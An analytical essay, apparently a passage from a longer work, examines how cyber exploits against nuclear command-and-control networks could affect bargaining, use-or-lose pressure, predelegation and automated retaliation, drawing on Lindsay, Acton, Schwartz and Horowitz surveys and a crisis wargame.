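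Bracken described an attacker that wants to coerce a president more than it wants to win a battle. In Senate testimony from April 2021, which Cimbala quotes, he imagined an enemy disabling American reconnaissance. Without it, precise strikes would become "blunt carpet bombing" and kill many more civilians, so a president might hesitate to strike at all. Bracken called this "nuclear digital brinkmanship". Brinkmanship is raising the risk of a disaster that both sides fear until one gives way.

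His 2020 paper describes a related tactic, "nuclear head games", in which a state moves nuclear weapons or raises its alert level without firing. The state is signaling that the crisis could get out of control because neither side fully understands its own forces, so the other side should be reasonable. Damaging a command network would make that warning more convincing because it would make the crisis harder to control.

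Attacking early might not work as coercion. A threat works by offering to spare the target something if it complies, and an attack that has already blinded a president's satellites leaves less to spare. The attacker would have to show that it could restore the satellites or that it was holding back something worse. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* cites research by Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who consider cyber operations cumbersome tools for coercion because exploits are hard to create and maintain.

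### Access that may not last

A state may lose its way into an opponent's network within a month if the owner replaces a component, updates the software or finds the intruder, whereas a missile in a silo will probably still work. Lindsay describes a further problem, which he calls the *cyber effectiveness window*. Once a war begins, the intruder's knowledge of the network quickly goes out of date, because fighting damages the network and the owner switches to wartime modes held in reserve.

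Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of losing access on each day of a crisis. The chance of still having access is about 48% after a week and about 25% after thirteen days, the length of time Kennedy and his advisers deliberated over Cuba. An officer who has spent years preparing the operation will want to use that access while it lasts. Russia's experience in Ukraine suggests that this is a reasonable view. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian cyber operations became much less sophisticated within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as the initial technical resources ran out.

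But losing access matters only if the state would have needed it. Most crises end without a war, and a government that attacks in the first week to avoid wasting an exploit may ruin a settlement that would have made the exploit unnecessary. The risk of losing access is therefore a reason to attack early mainly for leaders who already think war is likely. Lindsay says the idea that it would lead anyone to launch a surprise nuclear attack in peacetime "strains credibility".

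### What states have already done

Canopy Wing, a secret American Cold War programme, is the closest known precedent for an attack on NC3. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents about it, allegedly from a source in NATO. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, its aims included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. Lindsay quotes Warsaw Pact officials as saying that the programme "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines".

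Their alarm shows that they took the documents seriously, but not that the United States could have carried out the plan. Gartzke and Lindsay call the details sketchy. They infer that the operation must have been meant to accompany a strike on Soviet forces, because the United States would have had only one chance to use it. A blinded opponent would eventually recover and expect an attack, and its repairs would make much of the attacker's intelligence worthless. Gartzke and Lindsay also think it reasonable to assume that cyber operations have since joined American plans of this kind, which is plausible but also an inference.

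The reports about North Korea are more recent and concern a state that already had nuclear weapons. *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (Futter, 2016) said that senior American officials were considering cyberattacks on enemy missiles and command systems before launch, to supplement missile defence. In March 2017 the New York Times reported a secret American effort to interfere with North Korean missiles. Specialists differ in their confidence in this report. Lindsay writes only that the United States "may have" carried out such operations, while Cimbala lists diverting or preventing rocket launches among the things military cyber operations have already done.

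Lindsay's wording seems better. New missiles often fail in tests, so a failed launch is weak evidence of sabotage. Even if the newspaper was right, the sabotage was reportedly meant to slow a weapons programme, not to keep North Korea from retaliating during a crisis.

Attacks on conventional networks have better precedents. Israel reportedly used a cyber operation to disable Syria's air defences when it bombed a nuclear facility there in 2007. In 2026 cyber operations accompanied American military action in Venezuela (Operation Absolute Resolve) and Iran (Operation Epic Fury). Just Security briefly cites both as evidence that cyber operations are becoming an important addition to physical force, but does not say which networks the cyber operations affected.

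Venezuela, Iran and Syria did not have nuclear weapons. A president who disrupted their networks risked failure and perhaps conventional retaliation, but not the loss of an American city, so these cases are poor evidence of what the United States would do in a crisis with Russia or China. Still, a military that has found a tactic useful will probably include it in the next plan, and Russian and Chinese officers can expect the United States to do so.

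### Weapons to display and exploits to hide

Gartzke and Lindsay think a cyberattack that works and stays hidden is more dangerous than one the victim notices, because nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing what the other can do. Most writers on this subject worry about attacks that the victim notices.

Most military plans lose their value once the enemy knows them, but a state loses little by displaying its nuclear weapons. An opponent that has studied every missile still cannot be sure of stopping them all, and a single missile that gets through can destroy a capital. The Soviet Union, which was secretive about nearly everything else, paraded its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviets build a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks them, but it fails to deter an attack because they have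 not yet announced it.

A cyber exploit usually works only while it is secret. Stuxnet cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and patches for it appeared within weeks of its discovery. A government that claims it can disable a rival's launch network must give details to be believed, but the rival's technicians can use those details to repair the network. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the *cyber commitment problem*. Japan similarly could not use its ability to strike Pearl Harbor as a threat in 1941, because the Americans would have dispersed their fleet.

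Deterrence depends only partly on openness. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and missile submarines deter because nobody knows where they are. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that nuclear openness has limits. An opponent does not need to know where the weapons are, but it must believe that some will survive and that the order to fire will reach them. Military parades never proved much about whether the order would get through, so a cyber operation against NC3 attacks the part of deterrence that was always hardest to display.

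### A settlement that both sides miss

Political scientists often explain war as a failure of bargaining. War harms both sides, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. The two sides may fail to reach it if they disagree about how a war would go.

Suppose states A and B dispute an island worth 100. War would give A 50 on average, minus 200 times the chance that B retaliates with nuclear weapons. War would give B 20. B believes it has a 90% chance of being able to retaliate, but A has a hidden exploit in B's command network that cuts that chance to 10%.

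| | What B believes | What A knows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B retaliates | 90% | 10% |
| Value of war to A | 50 − 180 = −130 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Value of war to B | 20 | 20 |
| Shares for A that both prefer to war | 0 to 80 | 30 to 80 |

Any split that gives A between 30 and 80 is better than war for both sides. An even split would leave A 20 better off than war and B 30 better off. But B thinks that war would be a catastrophe for A, so it expects A to settle for nothing and offers nothing. A then prefers to fight.

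A could try to prove its strength by revealing the exploit. If B's technicians can remove it, the chance of retaliation returns to 90%, the value of war to A falls back to −130, and B is right to offer nothing. A could instead claim to have an exploit without revealing it, but it would have the same reason to claim this if it had none.

B may knowingly risk war even if it suspects that A has an exploit. Suppose B makes a single final offer. If it offers 30, A accepts whether or not it has an exploit, and B keeps 70. If it offers nothing, B keeps 100 when A has no exploit and gets 20 from war when A has one. Offering nothing is better for B on average if it thinks the chance of an exploit is below 37.5%. If it thinks the chance is 20%, it expects 84 from offering nothing, so it would accept that risk of war.

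This is why Lindsay considers the cyber commitment problem the most dangerous of the 21 routes to escalation he lists. Most of the others require somebody to panic, misunderstand or make a mistake, but in this one both governments can calculate correctly from what they know and still end up at war. Allies may add to the danger. A country under B's protection may take risks it would avoid if it knew that B might be unable to retaliate, and A's allies may be alarmed by A's boldness because they do not know the reason for it.

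The example assumes that A gets nothing without a war, but in many real disputes each side already holds something. If A held 40 of the prize and B could not take it without fighting, A would have no reason to start a war worth 30. To make war worth more than 40, A would need a better exploit, one that cut the chance of retaliation below 5%. The argument therefore applies best to a crisis in which the stronger state's position is under threat or its leaders badly want to change it.

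The outcome also depends on whether the target finds the exploit and can remove it. Gartzke and Lindsay work through the possibilities, including cases where the target wrongly thinks it has found an exploit.

| What the target finds | If there is an exploit | If there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | War becomes more likely | Deterrence holds |
| An exploit it cannot remove | The attacker can briefly extract concessions, or the target may feel pressure to launch | The attacker can bluff, or the target may feel pressure to launch |
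| An exploit it believes it has removed | Distrust makes the crisis worse | Distrust makes the crisis worse |

In the numerical example, the war might be prevented if B found the exploit and could not remove it in time, because B would then learn that war was worth 30 to A and have a reason to offer more. A resulting settlement might not last, since B could go back on it after repairing the network. Real leaders who found such an exploit might also react with fear instead of a better offer.

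### Whether the exploit is reliable enough

With these numbers, war is better for A than getting nothing only if the chance of retaliation is below 25%. An exploit that cut that chance from 90% to 50% would leave the value of war at −50 and give A no reason to fight. If the exploit either works as planned or fails completely, A must be more than 81% sure it will work.

It is hard to see how a government could justify that much confidence. Planners usually cannot test an exploit on its real target. Lindsay points out that engineers, by contrast, can test nuclear weapons on a range or simulate them with precise scientific models. The attacker would also have to predict how people would react, since officers who lose one network may improvise another.

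The harm from retaliation matters even more than the reliability of the exploit. The example puts this harm at 200, twice the value of the prize, but a government disputing an island might reasonably think that losing several cities was ten times as bad as losing the island. If the harm is 1,000, even a 10% chance of retaliation makes war worth −50, and A would fight only if the chance was below 5%. A leader who thinks this way needs an exploit that is almost certain to work, which nobody can demonstrate in advance.

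Leaders may overestimate an exploit's chance of working. Lindsay lists *counterforce overconfidence*, an attacker's mistaken belief that its operation has disabled the opponent's forces, as a separate danger. Suppose the cost is the original 200 and A is 95% sure that an exploit will work, when the real chance is 50%. A then values war at 22, when it is really worth −50. The unit that built the exploit will probably brief the president on how well it works, and few outsiders will have permission to check because the exploit must be kept secret from the opponent.

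### What a delay is worth

Acton thinks a cyberattack on an opponent's command network could at best be a "pause button" that delayed retaliation, and in practice it would probably delay some weapons for longer than others. He dismisses the idea of a cyber "kill switch" that would shut the network down permanently, because given enough time the opponent would find another way to send the order, if necessary without electronics.

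A delay achieves little by itself, because when it ends the opponent still has its weapons and now expects an attack. It helps only if the attacker uses it to destroy weapons that would otherwise have escaped or been fired.

Suppose B has 12 mobile launchers and A has a 90% chance of destroying each one in time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is about 72%. If a pause gives A enough time to raise its chance against each launcher to 98%, the chance of a survivor drops to about 22%, just below the 25% at which war became attractive to A in the bargaining example. But if B has 100 launchers, the chance that at least one survives is about 87% even with the pause.

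Missile defences would improve the attacker's odds somewhat, because a few missiles arriving at different times are easier to intercept than many arriving together. Submarines at sea would make the odds much worse, because an hour's delay does little to help the attacker find them. A delay therefore helps the attacker most against a small land-based force and hardly at all against Russia.

States may still develop cyber tools for attacking nuclear command networks. Acton points out that a government that has already spent heavily on missile defences and weapons for striking nuclear forces can add these tools for relatively little money. The opponent cannot see how well they work and may overestimate them.

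### Whether backups defeat the plan

Sceptics reply that a nuclear-armed state has several ways to send its orders. An essay in War on the Rocks describes any viable cyber threat as extremely unlikely because command systems are isolated from other networks and have robust backups. In the bargaining example, A needed to be 81% sure of success. If B has three independent routes for its launch order, A must block all of them, so it needs about a 93% chance of success against each.

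Those odds depend on the backups being independent and on people knowing how to use them. Bracken doubts the second condition and cites the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence. The hijackers disrupted American communications without trying to. NORAD asked three times for someone from the Federal Aviation Administration, the civilian air-traffic agency, to join the military's emergency conference. A representative joined fourteen minutes after the first request and knew nothing about emergency procedures. Officials did not carry out the plan for protecting the country's leaders because they did not know it or declined to follow it.

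At one point, President Bush was in the air and out of contact with the Pentagon, and his aircraft was heading for a base where crews were handling live nuclear weapons for an unrelated exercise. Bracken adds that Vladimir Putin sought reassurance about the higher American alert level, but the White House could not reach Bush for a reply. These events show that a much smaller shock than a nuclear war could disable procedures that looked sound on paper. Because nobody tried to order retaliation, they do not show that the United States would have been unable to do so.

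The kind of disorder Bracken describes makes a victim's communications more likely to break down, but it also makes the result harder for an attacker to rely on. The failures of that day were unplanned, and hardly anyone could have predicted which links would fail or for how long. A state planning a disarming strike needs particular links to fail at a particular time.

Backups also vary greatly between countries. Gartzke and Lindsay expect deterrence to hold best between two strong states such as the United States and Russia, whose command networks are hard to penetrate. They consider a confrontation between the United States and North Korea more dangerous because American agencies are highly skilled, North Korea's arsenal is small, and its leaders might go to the brink of war in the mistaken belief that they could still retaliate. The United States has a strong reason to prepare an exploit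 in North Korea's command network, since it might save American cities if deterrence failed, but preparing it in secret would make deterrence more likely to fail. Gartzke and Lindsay still think the total risk is tiny and that such exploits raise it only slightly.

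## How fear of losing control can lead to nuclear use

If a state discovers or suspects that a rival has hidden an exploit in its command network, its leaders may fear that they will soon be unable to fire their nuclear weapons. This fear can create *use-or-lose pressure*, the incentive to use weapons now because an enemy may soon destroy or disable them. Acton thinks this pressure could, in the most extreme case, lead a state to attempt a disarming strike. He considers it more likely that the state would launch a limited strike to terrify the opponent into backing down.

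### The argument and its weak points

The use-or-lose argument has four premises:

1. Leaders suspect that an opponent has compromised the links to their nuclear forces.
2. They expect those forces to become unusable soon.
3. They judge that using some or all of the weapons now is better than waiting.
4. They can still give the order.

Even if each of the four premises had a one-in-three chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, all four would hold in only about one crisis in 80. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and some premises are much weaker than others.

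Nuclear-armed states can easily come to suspect that an intruder has compromised their command and control systems, but they already live with some suspicion of this kind. Technicians can reduce it by switching to a communications line that the intruder probably has not reached.

The belief that the weapons will soon be unusable is harder to justify. If a cyberattack is only a "pause button", as Acton thinks, it delays a launch order but does not cancel it. Leaders whose technicians expect to restore a launch link in six hours have a reason to wait, and would have a reason to hurry only if they expected bombs or missiles to destroy the weapons first. That is most plausible in a conventional war that has already reached their missile bases. Even then, submarines at sea would probably survive. Acton notes that only the people aboard an American missile submarine know where it is during a patrol,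 so an intruder could not find its position in a network on shore.

China and Russia fear a disarming attack. Acton thinks Pakistan does too, and probably North Korea. The United States does not share this fear today, though he thinks it is less confident about the future.

The third premise depends on how waiting compares with firing one weapon as a warning. Suppose leaders count a full nuclear attack on their country as a loss of 100. If they wait, they lose 100 if such an attack is coming and nothing if it is not. If they fire, they lose 10 if the opponent backs down and 100 if it retaliates in full. If the two responses are equally likely, the average loss from firing is 55, so firing makes sense only if leaders are more than 55% sure that an attack is coming. Few leaders could be that sure from a suspicious network fault.

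Either of two changes in the assumptions makes firing much easier to justify. If the leaders are also losing a conventional war, and count that defeat as a loss of 30, they need to be only about 36% sure of an attack. If they are not losing but think the opponent is 90% likely to back down, they need to be only 19% sure. The result depends most on how a nuclear-armed opponent would react to a single nuclear explosion, and there is no past case to judge from. An opponent already preparing to attack is probably less likely to back down than one that is not, so these figures make firing look more justified than it is.

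At least one government takes seriously the idea that a limited nuclear strike could be useful. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said a review of American nuclear strategy was looking for limited options that might not lead to "an inexorable spiral". Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) also reports his warning that political leaders offered only large strikes might well refuse to order one. The most likely reason for refusing is that a leader who expects retaliation to destroy the country gains almost nothing by starting a full nuclear exchange.

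The fourth premise is in tension with the first. The argument holds only if leaders distrust their links but can still send orders through them, since leaders have little reason to panic if the links work well and cannot order a strike if they are dead. A limited strike also requires precise control, because one crew has to fire while hundreds of others do not. Leaders who think an intruder is in the network must consider that the order could be altered or reach the wrong crews. If a warning shot never left its silo, the opponent would learn that the launch system was broken.

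Doubt about its own weapons can make a government cautious, because a government that is unsure whether it could retaliate has a reason to settle the dispute. In the bargaining example, B's discovery of the exploit might have prevented a war in this way. I expect this effect to be strongest when leaders think the opponent wants concessions, and weakest when they think it wants to destroy them.

### Large and small arsenals

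The number of weapons matters most when leaders fear a physical attack. The Arms Control Association counts fewer than 800 strategic launchers each for the United States and Russia, about 550 for China, and about 96 for France and Britain combined. If an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, a state with 800 launchers would have about 40 left. A state with 20 would have one left on average and a 36% chance of losing them all. Its leaders would therefore have far more reason to fire early.

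A large arsenal gives less protection against a cyberattack than against a physical attack, because blocking one order can stop every launcher at once. If an intruder has a 10% chance of blocking the only command route to 800 launchers, there is a 10% chance that none of them receives the order. If 20 launchers have two independent routes, each with the same 10% chance of being blocked, the chance that none of them receives the order is only 1%.

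This may help explain why Russia still worries about losing one of the world's two largest arsenals. Britain has far fewer launchers, but it keeps them on submarines whose captains hold written instructions in case all communication is lost, so its leaders should feel little pressure to fire early. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites an estimate that China's arsenal will grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. That growth should make Chinese leaders less afraid of a physical attack, but it won't make their command network harder to break into.

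### Alerts, dispersal and electronic locks

A frightened government can also take steps short of firing to keep its weapons usable. These steps reduce its fear of losing the weapons but make accidents more likely.

A government that doubts its forces could fire in time may raise their alert level. Crews go to their posts, load weapons and complete some of the steps that normally separate an order from a launch. This leaves fewer chances to catch a false alarm or a mistaken order. The opponent may also see the preparations and copy them. An alert probably makes an intruder harder to find as well, because the networks carry unfamiliar traffic that technicians cannot compare with an ordinary day's. Some governments use alerts to frighten an opponent as well as to protect their own forces, and the opponent cannot easily tell which purpose an alert serves.

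*Dispersal* is an option for a state that doubts its weapons are safe where they are. Once mobile launchers have left their bases, an attacker has to find them again. But their crews no longer have the base's guards and cables. They depend more on radio, so an ordinary fault is more likely to cut them off, and an isolated crew may misjudge what the silence means. Dispersal may not protect the launchers if the intruder is inside the network that tracks them. A state could stop tracking them, much as American headquarters do not follow their submarines, but its commanders would then find it harder to tell whether a silent crew was still alive.

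Some states might go further and remove electronic locks from their weapons. Acton, citing Libicki, describes a fear that an intruder could subvert such a lock to block a genuine order. Removing the lock would end that fear, but it would also make it easier for a rogue crew or thieves to use a weapon without permission. This looks like a bad trade-off for most states, because they would give up certain protection to fix a speculative weakness. A government would also have to remove the locks in peacetime, so the added danger would last for years.

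### Predelegation

*Predelegation* means giving lower commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. It addresses the fear that nobody could order retaliation if the leaders die or lose contact with their forces. It also gives an attacker less reason to target the leaders or their communications. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, and some teams in wargames have also chosen delegation.

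One danger is that a commander mistakes a communications failure for an attack. Daniel Ellsberg, who helped plan American nuclear operations during the Cold War, interviewed military officers about this. Acton's main lesson from Ellsberg's account is that the officers tended to regard a communications blackout as an attack. Acton adds that technology has since made a complete blackout much less likely. But an attacker could deliberately cause one with a cyberattack, perhaps without wanting a nuclear war.

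A commander might also use the weapons when the conditions do not allow it. This risk increases with the number of people who hold the authority. If each had a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 1% with ten commanders and nearly 10% with a hundred. Acton fears that cyber threats would push states to give the authority to more people. A government that distrusts all its electronic links might give it to the officers who can pass on a launch order without electronics, who are numerous and mostly of lower rank.

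The risk of predelegating launch authority depends heavily on the conditions attached. A cyberattack alone could satisfy a rule that lets a commander fire after losing contact for an hour, but not one that also requires evidence of nuclear explosions. Acton states that the United States no longer predelegates launch authority. Its procedures for passing command to an airborne officer are secret, so outsiders cannot check what it does instead.

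### Perimeter and automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", that combined delegation with automation. Once officials had turned it on, sensors monitored radiation, seismic shocks and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system checked whether its communications link to the Soviet leadership was active. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

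Perimeter was only semi-automatic, because a person still had to decide. It also addressed the fear behind the use-or-lose argument, because leaders who trusted the system did not have to fire on a doubtful warning to ensure retaliation.

A cyberattack that cut the link would have met only one of Perimeter's two conditions, because the system also required evidence of an explosion. But if an intruder had been blocking the link when a weapon exploded by accident at a Soviet base, or when an enemy fired a single warhead as a warning, the official in the bunker would have received authority to launch even though the leaders were alive and perhaps negotiating.

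A fully automatic system would remove that official from the decision. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles might leave a president too little time to decide. Automation would remove the worry that a human might act too slowly, but most specialists oppose it because a machine could act just as quickly on a mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz note that there are almost no real data on nuclear war to train such a system. They also cite the 2010 stock market "flash crash," when automated trading wiped out around a trillion dollars in minutes. The market recovered, but the destruction from a mistaken nuclear launch could not be undone.

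A state that automated retaliation because it distrusted its networks would still depend on networks, and the automatic system would also give an intruder a new target. During the false alarms described earlier, officers examined the data and decided it was wrong. An intruder who wanted to trigger an automatic system would have to deceive only its sensors and software, and one who wanted to prevent retaliation could try to disable it.

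### Experiments on automated threats

A government might also automate nuclear use to make a threat more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war with a nuclear-armed state is not very convincing, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car, and lets the other driver see it, has a good chance of winning. Schwartz and Horowitz thought that handing the launch decision to a computer might have a similar effect. However, China, France, Britain and the United States have committed to limiting such automation.

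In a September 2023 survey, 800 British citizens read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read a second version, in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. Half were told that Putin would make the final decision, and the other half that artificial intelligence would launch the weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

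After the vague warning, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat, 56% did, and support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54% to 45%.

On average, people who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than people who read that Putin would decide, and the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake about 13 points higher. About 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11% of the other group.

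A second survey, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, omitted the statement that a computer, not Putin, would have the final say. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, 117 members of the British Parliament read all three kinds of threat. Their average answers varied much less than the public's.

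| | Vague warning | Explicit threat, no automation | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance that Russia uses one by accident | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The members were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, although they did not find the automated threat significantly more credible or an accident significantly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less certain about a machine they could not bargain with, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

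In their 2026 essay, Schwartz and Horowitz say that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. This is a little too broad, since automation did not make the threats more credible to members of Parliament, and the second public survey did not clearly show that it made respondents more willing to back down. The survey also told everyone that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, so Putin did not have to prove it. A real government would have to, and the details that convinced its opponent might help the opponent disable the system.

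The experiments tested a threat made during an invasion, so they provide little evidence about how leaders behave when they fear losing their own command links. They do suggest that governments might be tempted to automate nuclear launch for a separate reason, which is to support an invasion. A government could defend an automated system as protection against a disarming attack and later use it for that purpose.

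### What governments say they would do

States declare policies on attacks against their command systems to deter such attacks. These policies also indicate which operations a state might treat as grounds for nuclear use.

The current American administration relies on the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy from Donald Trump's first term. It reserves nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances", which "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples include attacks on nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal*. The 2022 review, under President Biden, set a goal of moving towards a declaration that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attacks. In March 2026 Colby told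 senators that there were no plans for another formal review and that the first-term policy was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026).

That passage of the 2018 review covers cyberattacks without naming them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, recounts that the administration deleted a reference to attacks on NC3 "in space and cyber space" after critics objected. The group thinks the deletion obscured the meaning without changing it. The review does not specify how much damage makes an attack "significant" or whether dormant code counts as an attack. This ambiguity is partly deliberate. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) quotes the 2018 review's intention to "retain some ambiguity" and recommends keeping it. Ambiguity may deter an opponent who would otherwise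 do as much damage as the policy allowed, but it does not help one who attacks a shared satellite for conventional reasons without realizing that this crosses a line.

The strategy review that Colby described in August concerns the guidance for using nuclear weapons. He and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, both confirmed that declared policy was unchanged. Correll described options ranging from "exquisite non-kinetic capability", which presumably includes cyber operations, through conventional forces to a limited nuclear exchange. NBC News reported that the review would give less weight to damage limitation. If so, Chinese and Russian leaders would have less reason to fear for their forces. But Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) notes that the Pentagon will not publish the review, so those leaders may not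 believe that its priorities have changed.

*Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, November 2024) lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible. One is an adversary's action "affecting" critically important state or military infrastructure whose loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". The clause does not mention cyber operations, but nothing in it excludes them, and "affecting" could cover much less than destruction. It also leaves unclear whether the disruption has to last, or whether a working backup would matter.

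Even when a condition is met, the President decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and the document makes uncertainty about the scale, time and place of their use one of its principles. Another condition is "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way. An intruder in the warning network could leave Russian leaders unsure whether their data was reliable. The document also calls for centralised command over nuclear use and does not mention Perimeter, so it does not indicate what would happen if the President could not be reached.

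North Korea's law of September 2022 goes furthest, calling for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command and control system over its nuclear forces. This provision is presumably meant to deter the United States and South Korea from trying to kill Kim Jong Un or cut him off from his forces. The law separately permits nuclear use if North Korea judges that an attack on its leadership or nuclear command is near, even a non-nuclear one.

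"Automatically" could mean a machine like the one in the British surveys, but the reference to a plan suggests officers with standing orders, which would be a form of predelegation. The law also does not define an attack or specify who decides that the command system is in danger. An American cyber operation to block North Korea's launch orders could meet the law's condition for a launch, if the officers noticed it and still had a way to fire.

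## What wargames and past cyber conflicts show

If fear of losing control drives leaders to use nuclear weapons first, they should be more willing to launch when they learn that an opponent can block their launch orders. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested this prediction with a wargame, an exercise in which people play a country's leaders in an imagined crisis. No intruder is publicly known to have disabled a nuclear-armed state's command network during a crisis, so such games are the closest thing to direct evidence. Real cyber conflicts provide far more evidence, but almost all of it concerns other targets.

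### The International Crisis Wargame

Over about two years, 580 people played the game in 115 teams, at ten places from Argentina to Thailand and online. They included naval officers, nuclear specialists, diplomats, technology workers and students. About 71% were American, and 16% described themselves as nuclear experts.

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which is evenly matched with its neighbour, "Other State". Both have nuclear weapons. In the *uprising* scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in a border region of Our State, takes control of the region and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the *invasion* scenario, Other State invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. For each scenario, the team wrote a plan, choosing from sixteen possible actions, and each player then answered a survey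 about their reasons.

The teams differed only in what they read on two handouts. One handout described either an exploit the team could use against Other State's NC3 or a lack of access. The other described either a similar exploit that Other State could use against the team's NC3 or no vulnerability. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so some teams had only an exploit, some only a vulnerability, some both and some neither. The handouts described the two exploits in nearly the same words. Each was highly likely to succeed and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

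The researchers compared three predictions. Fear might lead vulnerable teams to fire early, raise their alert level or delegate launch authority. Doubt might instead make those teams cautious. Misplaced confidence might lead teams with an exploit to take the greatest risks.

### What the teams did

In the uprising scenario, no team used nuclear weapons. Most chose diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations, although 33% put nuclear forces on alert. In the invasion scenario, 81% put nuclear forces on alert, 85% launched air attacks and 9% used nuclear weapons.

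| What the team had | Nuclear alert, uprising | Cyberattack on NC3, invasion | Nuclear use, invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | just over 30% (with the group below) | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | just over 30% (with the group above) | 0% |

Almost 90% of the teams with an exploit went on alert after the invasion. Teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

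If the four groups were about equal in size, only about nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had an exploit. If exploits made no difference, the chance of all those teams having one would be less than one in 500. But the gap between 21% and 11% is only about three teams and could easily be due to chance. The alert figures for the uprising are also weak evidence, because a gap that large between teams with and without an exploit would appear by chance about one time in five.

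After the invasion, 43 teams explicitly described a counterforce campaign in their plans, an effort to destroy or disable Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on a cyberattack against its NC3, and another 19 combined the cyberattack with other attacks, such as air strikes on nuclear weapons. Only four planned a counterforce campaign without a cyberattack, and none of them had received an exploit. One team with only an exploit planned to launch the cyberattack and then "use conventional attacks to destroy Other Country's nuclear weapons".

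### Fear made players more cautious

Among players whose team had only a vulnerability, 60% said after the uprising that the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48% said so after the invasion. One explained that "we didn't think we'd be able to" use them. No team's plan gave fear of a vulnerability as a reason for nuclear use. Most players in one team reported that their vulnerability had pushed them towards nuclear use, but that team also had an exploit, and most of its members thought the exploit had influenced them too.

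This is a serious problem for the claim that fear drives first use. Vulnerable teams in the game faced most of the conditions that the use-or-lose argument requires. They knew that the opponent could block their launch orders and, after the invasion, that it was considering a nuclear strike. They still did not conclude that firing was better than waiting. Some doubted that their weapons would work, and others were unwilling to use nuclear weapons first under any pressure. One player pushed for nuclear use as head of state and reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the team.

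Fear could still lead to nuclear use despite this result. About 28 teams had only a vulnerability. If one in ten such teams were prone to use nuclear weapons, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 28 would do so. Even a rare response matters because one government behaving unusually is enough to start a nuclear war.

The victims' caution is not entirely reassuring either, because a government that expects a vulnerable opponent to hold back has more reason to look for an exploit in that opponent's network.

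### Confidence and delegation

Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in one's own exploit is a greater danger than fear of the other side's. Players tended to treat their exploit as reliable and their vulnerability as fixable. Many vulnerable teams planned repairs even though, according to their handout, it was unclear how to make any.

The teams without an exploit provide the best evidence of overconfidence. They had read that they had no access to Other State's NC3, yet just over 30% of them included a cyberattack on it in their invasion plans, and many made it central. Teams with an exploit provide weaker evidence, because their handout gave it a high probability of success and they had reason to believe the handout. Those teams mainly show how leaders might behave once they are confident in an exploit, whether or not that confidence is justified.

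Players most often said they used the exploit to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also considered it less escalatory than other options because it was covert. That assumption is risky because the attack would cut a nuclear-armed government off from its weapons during an invasion.

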